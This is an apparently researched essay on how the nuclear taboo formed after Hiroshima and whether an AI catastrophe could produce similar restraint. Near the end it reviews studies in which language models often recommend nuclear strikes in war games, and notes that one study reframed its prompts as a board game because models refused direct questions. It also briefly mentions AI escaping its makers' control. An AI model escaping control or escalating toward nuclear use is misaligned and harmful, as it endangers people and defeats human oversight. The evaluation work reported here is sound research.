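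Some officials feared that this approval would not last once people learned how the victims had died. They had the example of poison gas, which armies had used successfully in the First World War and left unused in the Second. In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists had suggested that public disapproval might make the atomic bomb unusable in the same way. When news of deaths from radiation began to arrive from Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, set about playing it down. That November Groves told a Senate committee that radiation was a pleasant way to die, as Koch and Wells (2019) recount in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?*

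In 1946 Harvey Bundy, a former aide to Stimson, wrote that the height at which the bomb exploded would keep radioactive poisoning to a minimum, so that nobody could accuse the United States of using gas. The historian Barton Bernstein thinks this is probably untrue, because officials had given radioactivity little thought before Hiroshima. Bundy's remark is better evidence of what worried them after the bombing.

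### Approval of the bombings since 1945

American approval of the bombings fell slowly over the following decades. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) reports that Gallup found 85% approval in 1945, 53% in 1990, and between 53% and 59% in four more polls up to 2005. In Pew's 2015 survey, 56% called the bombings justified and 34% did not. In June 2025, 35% called them justified, 31% said they were not, and a third were unsure.

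Much of the apparent sharp drop since 2015 in the share who call the bombings justified may come from a change in the answer options. The 2025 survey offered "not sure" as an answer, and the 2015 survey did not. The share who call the bombings unjustified has hardly changed.

These polls are also weak evidence that remembering Hiroshima produced the taboo. A majority of Americans have opposed using nuclear weapons first since the mid-1950s, yet a majority still approved of the 1945 bombings in 1990. Many people must have believed both that Hiroshima was a justified end to a terrible war and that it should never happen again. Tannenwald suggests that the growing stigma on nuclear weapons may instead have changed how Americans judged the bombings. Declining racism towards the Japanese may also have contributed to this change.

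### Four ways the taboo grew

If the bombing did not create the taboo, something after 1945 must have. Tannenwald describes four processes, which she calls pathways: decisions by individual leaders, states' use of moral arguments against their rivals, pressure from society, and the repeated non-use of nuclear weapons.

Truman is Tannenwald's main early example of an individual leader's influence on the taboo. He halted the atomic bombing on 10 August 1945, after receiving reports and photographs of its effects. When he later refused to give the armed forces custody of the bomb, he said that it had no military use and served to "wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He also began an enormous nuclear build-up, but Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president before him, the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all.

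The Stockholm petition of 1950 shows how a state could use moral argument against a rival. The World Peace Council, a communist-led organisation, called for a ban on nuclear weapons and quickly collected 500 million signatures worldwide. The Soviet Union had a larger conventional army than the West and relied less on the bomb, so a ban would have weakened it less. China's leaders joined the campaign hoping to discourage American nuclear use in Korea. American officials dismissed such appeals as propaganda, and the motives behind them were partly cynical. Even so, both superpowers felt they had to attend disarmament talks to look respectable, and their attendance helped keep the idea of a ban alive.

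Public pressure grew after the first large hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, which scattered fallout, or radioactive dust, around the globe. Protesters in North America, Western Europe and Japan marched, bought newspaper advertisements and sailed boats into the testing zones. Albert Schweitzer, a famous physician and humanitarian, warned of the danger in radio broadcasts. Western governments monitored peace groups and withheld information about radiation, but in 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended their tests. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere. No government had agreed to stop testing a weapon before.

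Of the four pathways, repeated non-use depends least on the memory of Hiroshima. It works like custom in law, where people come to feel bound by what they have long done, whatever their original reasons. The Korean War was an early instance. Shortages of bombs and targets had contributed to American restraint, but afterwards a new group of Joint Chiefs worried that the war had set a precedent. They asked for a clearer decision on whether they could use nuclear weapons in the next war.

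### Dulles's campaign

John Foster Dulles was the stigma's most determined opponent. In October 1953 he told the National Security Council, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Later that month Eisenhower approved a policy that treated nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions. All the armed services included small nuclear weapons in their plans, and in December 1954 NATO adopted a policy of using such weapons first against a Soviet conventional attack.

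Changing the war plans was the easier part of conventionalization. Dulles also had to persuade the public that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was what he called a "false distinction". He pointed out that the Allies had destroyed German cities without atomic bombs. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands off the Chinese coast, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". In a 1957 *Foreign Affairs* article, Dulles wrote that new designs could largely confine the blast and radiation to chosen targets.

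Dulles may have looked for a suitable occasion to break the taboo. In 1954 he and Admiral Radford discussed using atomic bombs to save the besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and McGeorge Bundy believed that they also wanted to make the bombs internationally acceptable. Schelling thought the island crisis might have given Dulles a better chance, since American forces could have used nuclear weapons against an invasion fleet with no civilians nearby, but China did not send one.

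By 1957 Dulles was conceding defeat, at least for now. He told the Council that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that a country that used them would look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". He also reported that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, believed for deeply religious reasons that using them was wrong. The following year Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed his policy of threatening massive nuclear retaliation. In August 1958 he told advisers that world opinion had more power than the new thermonuclear weapons to oblige the United States to follow certain policies.

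The campaign partly succeeded, because the war plans survived it. When Eisenhower left office in 1961, his officials still had not agreed on whether to drop the assumption that nuclear weapons were militarily conventional. But the public did not accept nuclear weapons as ordinary, even after two men with the American government behind them had spent five years trying to persuade it. This is hard to explain if the taboo was only a rule that powerful states made for their own convenience.

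### The survivors

The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, known in Japan as hibakusha, had little part in public debate for most of these years. Terumi Tanaka, who was 13 when the Nagasaki bomb fell, said in his *Nobel Prize lecture* (2024) that the occupying forces had silenced survivors for seven years and that the Japanese government had then abandoned them. Many also suffered illness and discrimination.

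Some accounts got out. The Australian journalist Wilfred Burchett sent his report from Hiroshima by Morse code to avoid the censors. John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, published in 1946, told the stories of six survivors. It sold over a million copies within six months, according to the Nuclear Museum, but a ban kept it out of Japan until 1949. That year the Nagasaki doctor Takashi Nagai published *The Bells of Nagasaki*, though occupation officials insisted that he add an appendix about the sack of Manila by Japanese troops. In October 1949, citizens of Hiroshima broke occupation rules to hold the first rally that openly demanded the abolition of the bomb.

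A hydrogen bomb test turned this scattered testimony into a national movement. On 1 March 1954, fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific fell on Japanese fishing boats. All 23 crew members of one of them, the *Lucky Dragon*, developed acute radiation sickness. A petition against nuclear weapons and tests then gathered more than 30 million signatures in Japan. The first world conference against the bomb met in Hiroshima in August 1955. A year later, at the second conference in Nagasaki, survivors founded Nihon Hidankyo, a national confederation of survivors' groups that demanded the abolition of nuclear weapons and compensation from the Japanese state.

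Survivors reached a large foreign audience mainly from the late 1970s. As fear of nuclear war grew in Europe, organisers of mass rallies invited them to speak. Nearly 40 representatives of Nihon Hidankyo went to the United Nations special sessions on disarmament in 1978 and 1982. From 2013 survivors also testified at three international conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. The conferences led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in July 2017. At that year's Nobel ceremony, Setsuko Thurlow, a survivor who had campaigned for the treaty, spoke of survivors' solidarity with people harmed by nuclear tests (Thurlow (2017), in *International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN)*).

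The Norwegian Nobel Committee (2024) gave Nihon Hidankyo the Peace Prize for its efforts to rid the world of nuclear weapons and for showing through testimony that nobody must ever use them again. The Committee said survivors had contributed greatly to the nuclear taboo, and that the taboo was under pressure from nuclear threats and the modernisation of arsenals. Accepting the prize, Tanaka described walking through Nagasaki three days after the bomb, which killed five of his relatives. He said the deaths he saw "could hardly be described as human deaths".

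### Which memory restrained leaders?

The Committee's claim is hard to test because "the memory of Hiroshima" can mean leaders' knowledge of what the bomb does, the public's revulsion, or survivors' testimony.

Truman is the clearest case of a leader restrained by knowledge of the bomb's effects. But Eisenhower and Dulles also knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they wanted to be free to use smaller bombs. Later leaders had other frightening experiences to draw on. Schelling thought the revulsion that Kennedy and some of his advisers felt came partly from the Cuban missile crisis, when they feared for their own country.

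Public revulsion appears in the documents far more often. Dulles and Eisenhower complained about it for years. It is less certain that Hiroshima caused this revulsion, since people might equally have dreaded a future war. The best sign that Hiroshima itself mattered is that American officials worried about being accused of racism during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. The accusation had force because the only victims of atomic attack so far were Japanese.

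None of the officials whom Tannenwald quotes in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* mentions a survivor's testimony. The dates also suggest that organised testimony did not play a large early role. Dulles was already complaining of a taboo in 1953, three years before survivors founded Nihon Hidankyo and some 25 years before its delegates spoke at the United Nations. Survivors may have influenced leaders indirectly, through the public, and Americans could read six survivors' stories very early in Hersey's book. But five years after it came out, a majority of Americans still supported using atomic weapons in Korea.

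It is therefore more plausible that survivors helped maintain and spread the taboo than that they created it. The 2017 treaty is the strongest evidence of their influence, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### Fear of fallout

Fear of contaminated food may have moved the public of the 1950s more than the memory of Hiroshima did. By July 1953 scientists had detected strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in milk products and animal bones. Tannenwald herself says that fear of the health and environmental effects of testing drove the largest protests. American opinion turned against first use in the mid-1950s, around the time of the Bikini test. Even in Japan, the great petition came after a fishing boat returned with radioactive tuna.

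In April 1954, Hideki Yukawa, a Japanese physicist and Nobel laureate, said that the Japanese had very sad memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that the Bikini test was different because it had happened in peacetime. He asked how anyone could imagine the power of the new weapon if a mere test was so dangerous. *The Visit of Prof. Hideki Yukawa to Kochi* (2022) reproduces the *New York Times* report of his remarks.

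Fallout explains the size of the protest movement and the test ban better than the memory of Hiroshima does, but it does not explain how the stigma began. An American diplomat was already describing the bomb's monstrous reputation in Asia in 1950, and Dulles complained of the taboo a year before the Bikini test. Fear of contaminated milk is also a stronger reason to oppose hundreds of tests than to oppose dropping one small bomb on a distant battlefield. The taboo also kept growing in the later 1960s, when many activists had turned from nuclear weapons to the Vietnam War.

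The two fears probably strengthened each other. Tannenwald argues that the protest movement taught people to see nuclear weapons less as large explosives and more as something like poison. Groves had tried to prevent this comparison in 1945. The fishermen who fell sick in 1954 made the radiation deaths of Hiroshima harder to dismiss, and Hiroshima had already shown what radiation could do to a city.

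### Does testimony change minds?

Takashi (2018), in *How have A-bomb survivors' testimonies influenced American high school students?*, surveyed 1,014 students who had heard survivors speak. After a 2015 talk at a New York school, 13 of the 49 students who answered said their views of atomic bombs and survivors had changed significantly, and 16 said their views had changed slightly. After a 2014 talk at the same school, 9 of 58 reported a significant change and 29 a slight one. Many of those whose views had changed said they had not known the bomb's real impact.

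Even these modest results may overstate the effect, because students who have just met a survivor may feel they ought to have been moved. The question also did not measure whether they would support a nuclear strike.

Koch and Wells did ask about a strike, but they gave respondents written information rather than a survivor's account. Respondents chose between nuclear and conventional weapons for destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons facility. Without details of the consequences, 22% preferred the nuclear strike, compared with 14% of those who read what each kind of attack would do to civilians. The information had a larger effect on approval of a nuclear strike ordered by the president, which fell from 67% to 35%.

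Such a change may not last. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, tested messages about the legality of nuclear use, its military effectiveness and the precedent it would set, and also showed people opposing arguments. Most messages had small effects that the counter-arguments could reverse. The warning that America's enemies might follow its example reduced support for nuclear use the most. If that holds for real debates, appealing to Americans' own safety may encourage restraint more than appealing to what happened in 1945.

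Large death tolls can also dull people's feelings, which psychologists call psychic numbing. In experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that psychic numbing and other biases increased support for nuclear strikes. Opponents of nuclear weapons also became more accepting of their use as the expected number of American military deaths rose. One survivor's story may counter numbing better than a death toll, but it would have to compete with people's concern for their own soldiers.

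### When the survivors are gone

Japan had 91,105 registered hibakusha at the end of March 2026, with an average age of 86.66, according to Jiji Press' *Number of Hibakusha Drops to 91,100*. That was 8,025 fewer than a year earlier and down from a peak of 372,264 in 1981. Nihon Hidankyo's member groups in 13 of Japan's 47 prefectures have disbanded, and the confederation plans to decide by the summer of 2027 whether to dissolve, according to Jiji Press' *Aging of Hibakusha Puts Nihon Hidankyo at Crossroads* (2026).

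Others are starting to take over from the survivors. Survivors' children already lead five of the prefectural groups, and Hiroshima's city government trains "memory keepers", who learn a survivor's story and tell it for them. In April 2025 the city had about 240 memory keepers and only 29 survivors still willing and able to speak in public, according to The Japan Times. The Nobel Committee believes that this kind of remembrance can help to maintain the taboo, but it is unclear whether a second-hand story has the same effect on an audience.

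The American physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had worked on the wartime bomb project, thought the memory could survive without witnesses if it became sacred. Writing on the bombing's fortieth anniversary in 1985, he compared the vast commemorations to major religious holidays. He called this "sanctification of Hiroshima" one of the most hopeful developments of the nuclear era. Weinberg also believed that the Hiroshima bomb had saved lives, so his hope did not depend on people agreeing that the attack was wrong.

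Schelling, who quoted Weinberg in his Nobel lecture, wondered whether this feeling was confined to Western culture. He took some comfort from the example of Soviet leaders, whom few people in the 1950s would have expected to share it. A critic in The New York Review of Books objected that treating Hiroshima religiously cuts the bombing off from the war before it, including Japan's attacks on China and Pearl Harbor. This is also a practical problem, because people in countries that Japan invaded may not revere a memory of Hiroshima that leaves out their own dead.

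The taboo also has supports that do not depend on reverence. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal limit on using nuclear weapons when it joined the arrangements for a nuclear-free zone in Latin America. In 1978 it and other nuclear powers promised not to use them against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Young Americans, despite their distance from the war, are also less likely than older ones to think the bombings were justified. In Pew's 2025 survey, 27% of adults under 30 called them justified and 44% unjustified, while 48% of those aged 65 and over called them justified. But disapproving of the 1945 bombings is easier than opposing a nuclear strike during a war, and most Americans in the Iran survey experiment did not oppose one.

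## Whether a remembered AI catastrophe could produce similar restraint

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that a limited disaster would lead to restraint, as they believe the bombing of Hiroshima did with nuclear weapons. They call such a disaster a warning shot, meaning that it does serious harm but leaves people able to act against a larger danger. *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a survivable AI disaster would improve humanity's chances. It starts from the belief that the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made a nuclear war between the superpowers less likely. The post describes this belief as based on intuition, not research, and does not propose causing a disaster.

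The argument depends on four claims:

1. A norm is part of the reason why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945.
2. That norm grew out of the memory of a catastrophe.
3. An AI disaster could be as visible as Hiroshima, as easy to blame on the technology, and as survivable.
4. People would draw from it a rule against some act that governments can clearly define and forbid.

American records give fairly good support to the claim that a norm against nuclear use restrained leaders, although those leaders also feared for their reputation and worried about precedent. The claim that the memory of Hiroshima created this norm is weaker. Hiroshima showed what the bomb did to people, but most Americans approved of the bombing at the time, and the taboo took more than a decade of protest, diplomacy and non-use to form. Hiroshima is therefore not a precedent for an AI disaster producing a norm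 by itself.

The world's response to Hiroshima was not unified in 1945, so disagreement after an AI disaster would not rule out a norm later. This weakens a common objection to the analogy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Several of them argue that the world responded to Hiroshima with unity but has no such consensus on AI's risks. Hatz thinks the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can warn against policies that won't work and make ambitious proposals respectable to discuss.

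### Would people notice, and blame AI?

A single bomb destroyed Hiroshima in one morning, and within a day the American government had announced what it was. AI may do its harm less visibly. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that even a powerful AI might take years to change much, and that governments may not recognise the moment when it becomes dangerous. In 1949 American and British aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet test on paper filters, but nobody has a comparable way to detect a dangerous computer program.

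*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares AI to nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain global damage that could follow a nuclear war, rather than to a nuclear attack. Its examples include disinformation that makes people distrust one another and fake media that weaken democratic debate. If most of the harm from AI is like this, people may never have a single event like Hiroshima to remember.

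People might not see even a sudden disaster as an AI disaster. If a terrorist released an engineered virus after getting advice from an AI model, investigators would first have to establish that someone had made the virus, and scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Investigators would then have to show that the terrorist had needed the model's help, and the company might not have kept the conversation logs. If trading software crashed the financial system, which is one of the LessWrong post's examples, regulators could blame the software, the bank that ran it or the traders who panicked.

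People might also blame AI for a catastrophe without restraining it. In 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American Southeast, and drivers queued for petrol. The government then ordered pipeline companies to improve their security. After an AI-assisted attack, people would probably demand better defences too, and many of those defences would use AI. Hiroshima similarly led Stalin to speed up work on the Soviet bomb, even though it horrified people.

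A survivable AI catastrophe may also fail to produce restraint. After Hiroshima, anyone could imagine a thousand such bombs, but people who manage to stop an AI system may take that as proof that they can stop the next one. The disaster the post's author fears most, involving machines far more capable than people, might leave nobody to remember it.

A military AI system killing many people in one place would perhaps be the event most like Hiroshima, because the harm would be sudden and the system's role obvious. But the public might then turn against that weapon, or the army that used it, without opposing the development of AI.

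### A rule against what?

The most serious flaw in the analogy is that the nuclear taboo forbids using the bomb but not owning it, and the world's arsenals grew while the taboo was forming. Many warnings about AI concern development itself, because a sufficiently capable system might escape its makers' control without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon. A norm modelled on the taboo would not prevent this, since companies could still build the system.

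Governments did try to control the development of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Drawing on earlier historical work, Hatz describes 1944 to 1951 as a period when proposals that would normally have seemed naive received serious attention. The United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing that an international body control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The shock of the bombing therefore created an opportunity to stop states from building bombs, but governments missed it.

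The American test at Bikini in 1954 may be a better model than Hiroshima for those who want to limit AI development. It harmed people by accident, and the outcry helped bring about the 1963 ban on atmospheric testing. But the ban moved tests underground, and both superpowers kept designing new weapons.

A rule against developing dangerous AI would also need a clear boundary. Schelling's convention worked because everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that AI has no comparable boundary. A reactor can produce electricity without bomb-grade uranium, but a model that helps scientists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Many organisations also develop AI. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two.

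Everyday use of AI makes the boundary still harder to defend. American arms controllers gave up very little to keep the nuclear rule simple when they dismissed the 1970s proposal to generate electricity from small thermonuclear explosions. People already use AI at work and at home, and few would give up all of it to keep a rule about AI equally simple.

Computer chips offer the most promising place to draw a line. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track. But a limit on computing power would have the same weakness as a limit on the size of nuclear weapons, because no number stands out. Developers who learned to train equally capable models with fewer chips could stay below the limit. Once someone releases a finished model openly, others can copy it without training their own.

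In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, written for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) still sees merit in stigma. He suggests a global treaty, similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would make it shameful for governments to seek an advantage from especially dangerous kinds of AI. By "nuclear taboo" he means the stigma on operating outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas Tannenwald means the prohibition on first use. His version suits AI better because it concerns who may have a technology. But he concedes that AI is easy to copy and affects all of society, and suggests starting with narrower problems such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing.

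A norm against a dangerous kind of AI might also form too slowly. Eisenhower and Dulles were still trying to overcome the nuclear taboo a decade after Hiroshima, and McNamara notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force. AI companies release new models every few months, so if the norm took as long to form as the nuclear taboo did, developers could build many generations of systems in the meantime.

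### Norms made before a catastrophe

Klyman and Piliero hope that policymakers will regulate AI without first suffering something like Hiroshima. States have sometimes regulated weapons this way. In October 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them on a large scale. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the idea in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for it. The weapons were close to battlefield use, since a Chinese company was already advertising one.

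The laser ban shows that states can forbid a weapon before it has victims. But the harm was easy to imagine, because everyone knows what blindness is and earlier wars had left many soldiers blind. Armies also gave up little. The ban forbids the use and transfer of weapons designed to blind, but states may still develop and own them, and may use lasers for aiming and measuring distance even if these sometimes blind people by accident. The ban is therefore a good precedent for banning a particular AI weapon but a poor one for halting the development of general AI systems.

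The other precedent concerns AI directly. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some commitment of this kind. No AI system had caused a nuclear disaster, so governments did not need one to agree on the principle.

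Leaders who promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons were also drawing on an existing fear of nuclear war. They gave up little, because few leaders want to let a machine make this decision. Their promises are also vague. The Modern War Institute cites Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar, who says it is often unclear whether keeping humans "in the loop" covers the assessment of early-warning data or recommendations about targets. A president could make the final choice and still depend on an AI system for all the information behind it.

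Klyman and Piliero give two more examples of states limiting their conduct while keeping the technology. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to station nuclear weapons in space but allows them to develop powerful space technology. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, but both countries kept the ability to do so. Such agreements are easier to reach than limits on development, but, like the nuclear taboo, they leave the capability in place.

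### Do AI models share the taboo?

AI also offers a way to examine how a memory survives without witnesses. Language models learn from human writing, including accounts of Hiroshima, so they might have absorbed the taboo if it can pass through text alone. Whether they have is of some practical importance. Kenneth Payne of King's College London said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that such systems already advise human strategists.

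In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told.

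At least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning use on the battlefield, in 95% of games. Claude crossed it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. In 76% of games, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule made its moves more violent than it had chosen. No model made even a minimal concession.

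The 95% figure may overstate actual nuclear use. Payne counts every action at or above a certain point on his scale, including some threats, so a model could be counted without having fired anything. Even so, the models often discussed using battlefield nuclear weapons as an ordinary way to pressure an opponent. Payne concludes that they distinguished limited from all-out nuclear war, but drew the line much higher than the human taboo does. He suggests that they may lack the fear that restrains people, or that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks because it has never been tested under enough pressure.

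Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, are less surprised. They point out that the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. On this account, the models learned more from what strategists wrote than from what survivors wrote.

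### The same question in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether language affects models' advice. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a fictional resource. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so the scenario is closer than Payne's games to the wars Tannenwald studied. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Depending on the version, the country was losing, level or winning comfortably, and a country that was winning comfortably did not need to launch. Each model answered each version 30 times in each of four languages.

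The table gives the share of runs in which selected models recommended a launch.

| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

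A second experiment separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. Given the "winning" version in English, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Because the question was in English both times, a faulty translation of it cannot explain the drop.

The Japanese answers also contained more moral language, although the prompt had none. In one run, Claude Opus faced certain defeat and accepted it, writing in Japanese that killing a defenceless country's civilians crossed a moral line. Touchent notes that Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for things that the atomic bombs damaged, as in "bombed piano" and "bombed streetcar". English has no equivalent. A model reasoning in Japanese may therefore be more likely to consider the victims.

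This is suggestive evidence that a community's way of writing about nuclear weapons can affect a model's advice, but it does not show that the models were remembering Hiroshima. The Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared only once across 8,646 recorded pieces of reasoning. Claude Sonnet's unnecessary launches stopped as completely in French as in Japanese. In the losing version, Claude Opus launched less often in each of the other three languages than in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the clearest effect specific to Japanese, but its Japanese reasoning described the launch as unnecessary and did not mention victims or morality. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

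Touchent tested only nuclear scenarios, so using Japanese may make some models more cautious about killing in general rather than about nuclear weapons in particular. Repeating the experiment with a chemical weapon would help separate the two explanations.

### How much depends on the game?

The third study, by Jensen and colleagues, produced very different numbers. It used 151 scenarios about real countries, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each version five times. In the crisis scenarios, they could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude never chose it. The models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

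Jensen and colleagues consider the rarity of nuclear use consistent with the taboo, but it could also mean that few of the scenarios made a nuclear attack look useful. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. A firm prohibition on nuclear use would not depend on the country, though the difference may lie mostly in threats, which the taboo does not cover.

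All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It crossed the nuclear threshold in 64% of Payne's games, launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs and chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. These figures are not directly comparable, since a long game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. But the gap is so large that differences in test design must explain much of it.

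Payne's own results also support this. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. *AI goes nuclear* (2026) reports that a senior RAND researcher asked whether the simulation's design encouraged escalation. The results of human war games have also varied with the setup and the players. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their war games of the 1950s, while its social scientists held back in theirs.

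Leaving out the human toll also matters, especially in Touchent's experiment, where the prompt told models to win and did not mention civilians. A model that launched may simply have solved a board game. Touchent used the board-game format because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates do not count those refusals, which are themselves a form of restraint. The objection is weaker against Payne, who wrote in a summary quoted in Belshaw's *It's so over* that the models showed little horror at all-out nuclear war even though they had been reminded about it.

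None of the three studies tested human players on the same scenarios, so they cannot show whether the models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Many Americans, after all, favoured a nuclear strike in surveys when it was more likely to succeed. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and the leading companies have since released newer ones that may behave differently.
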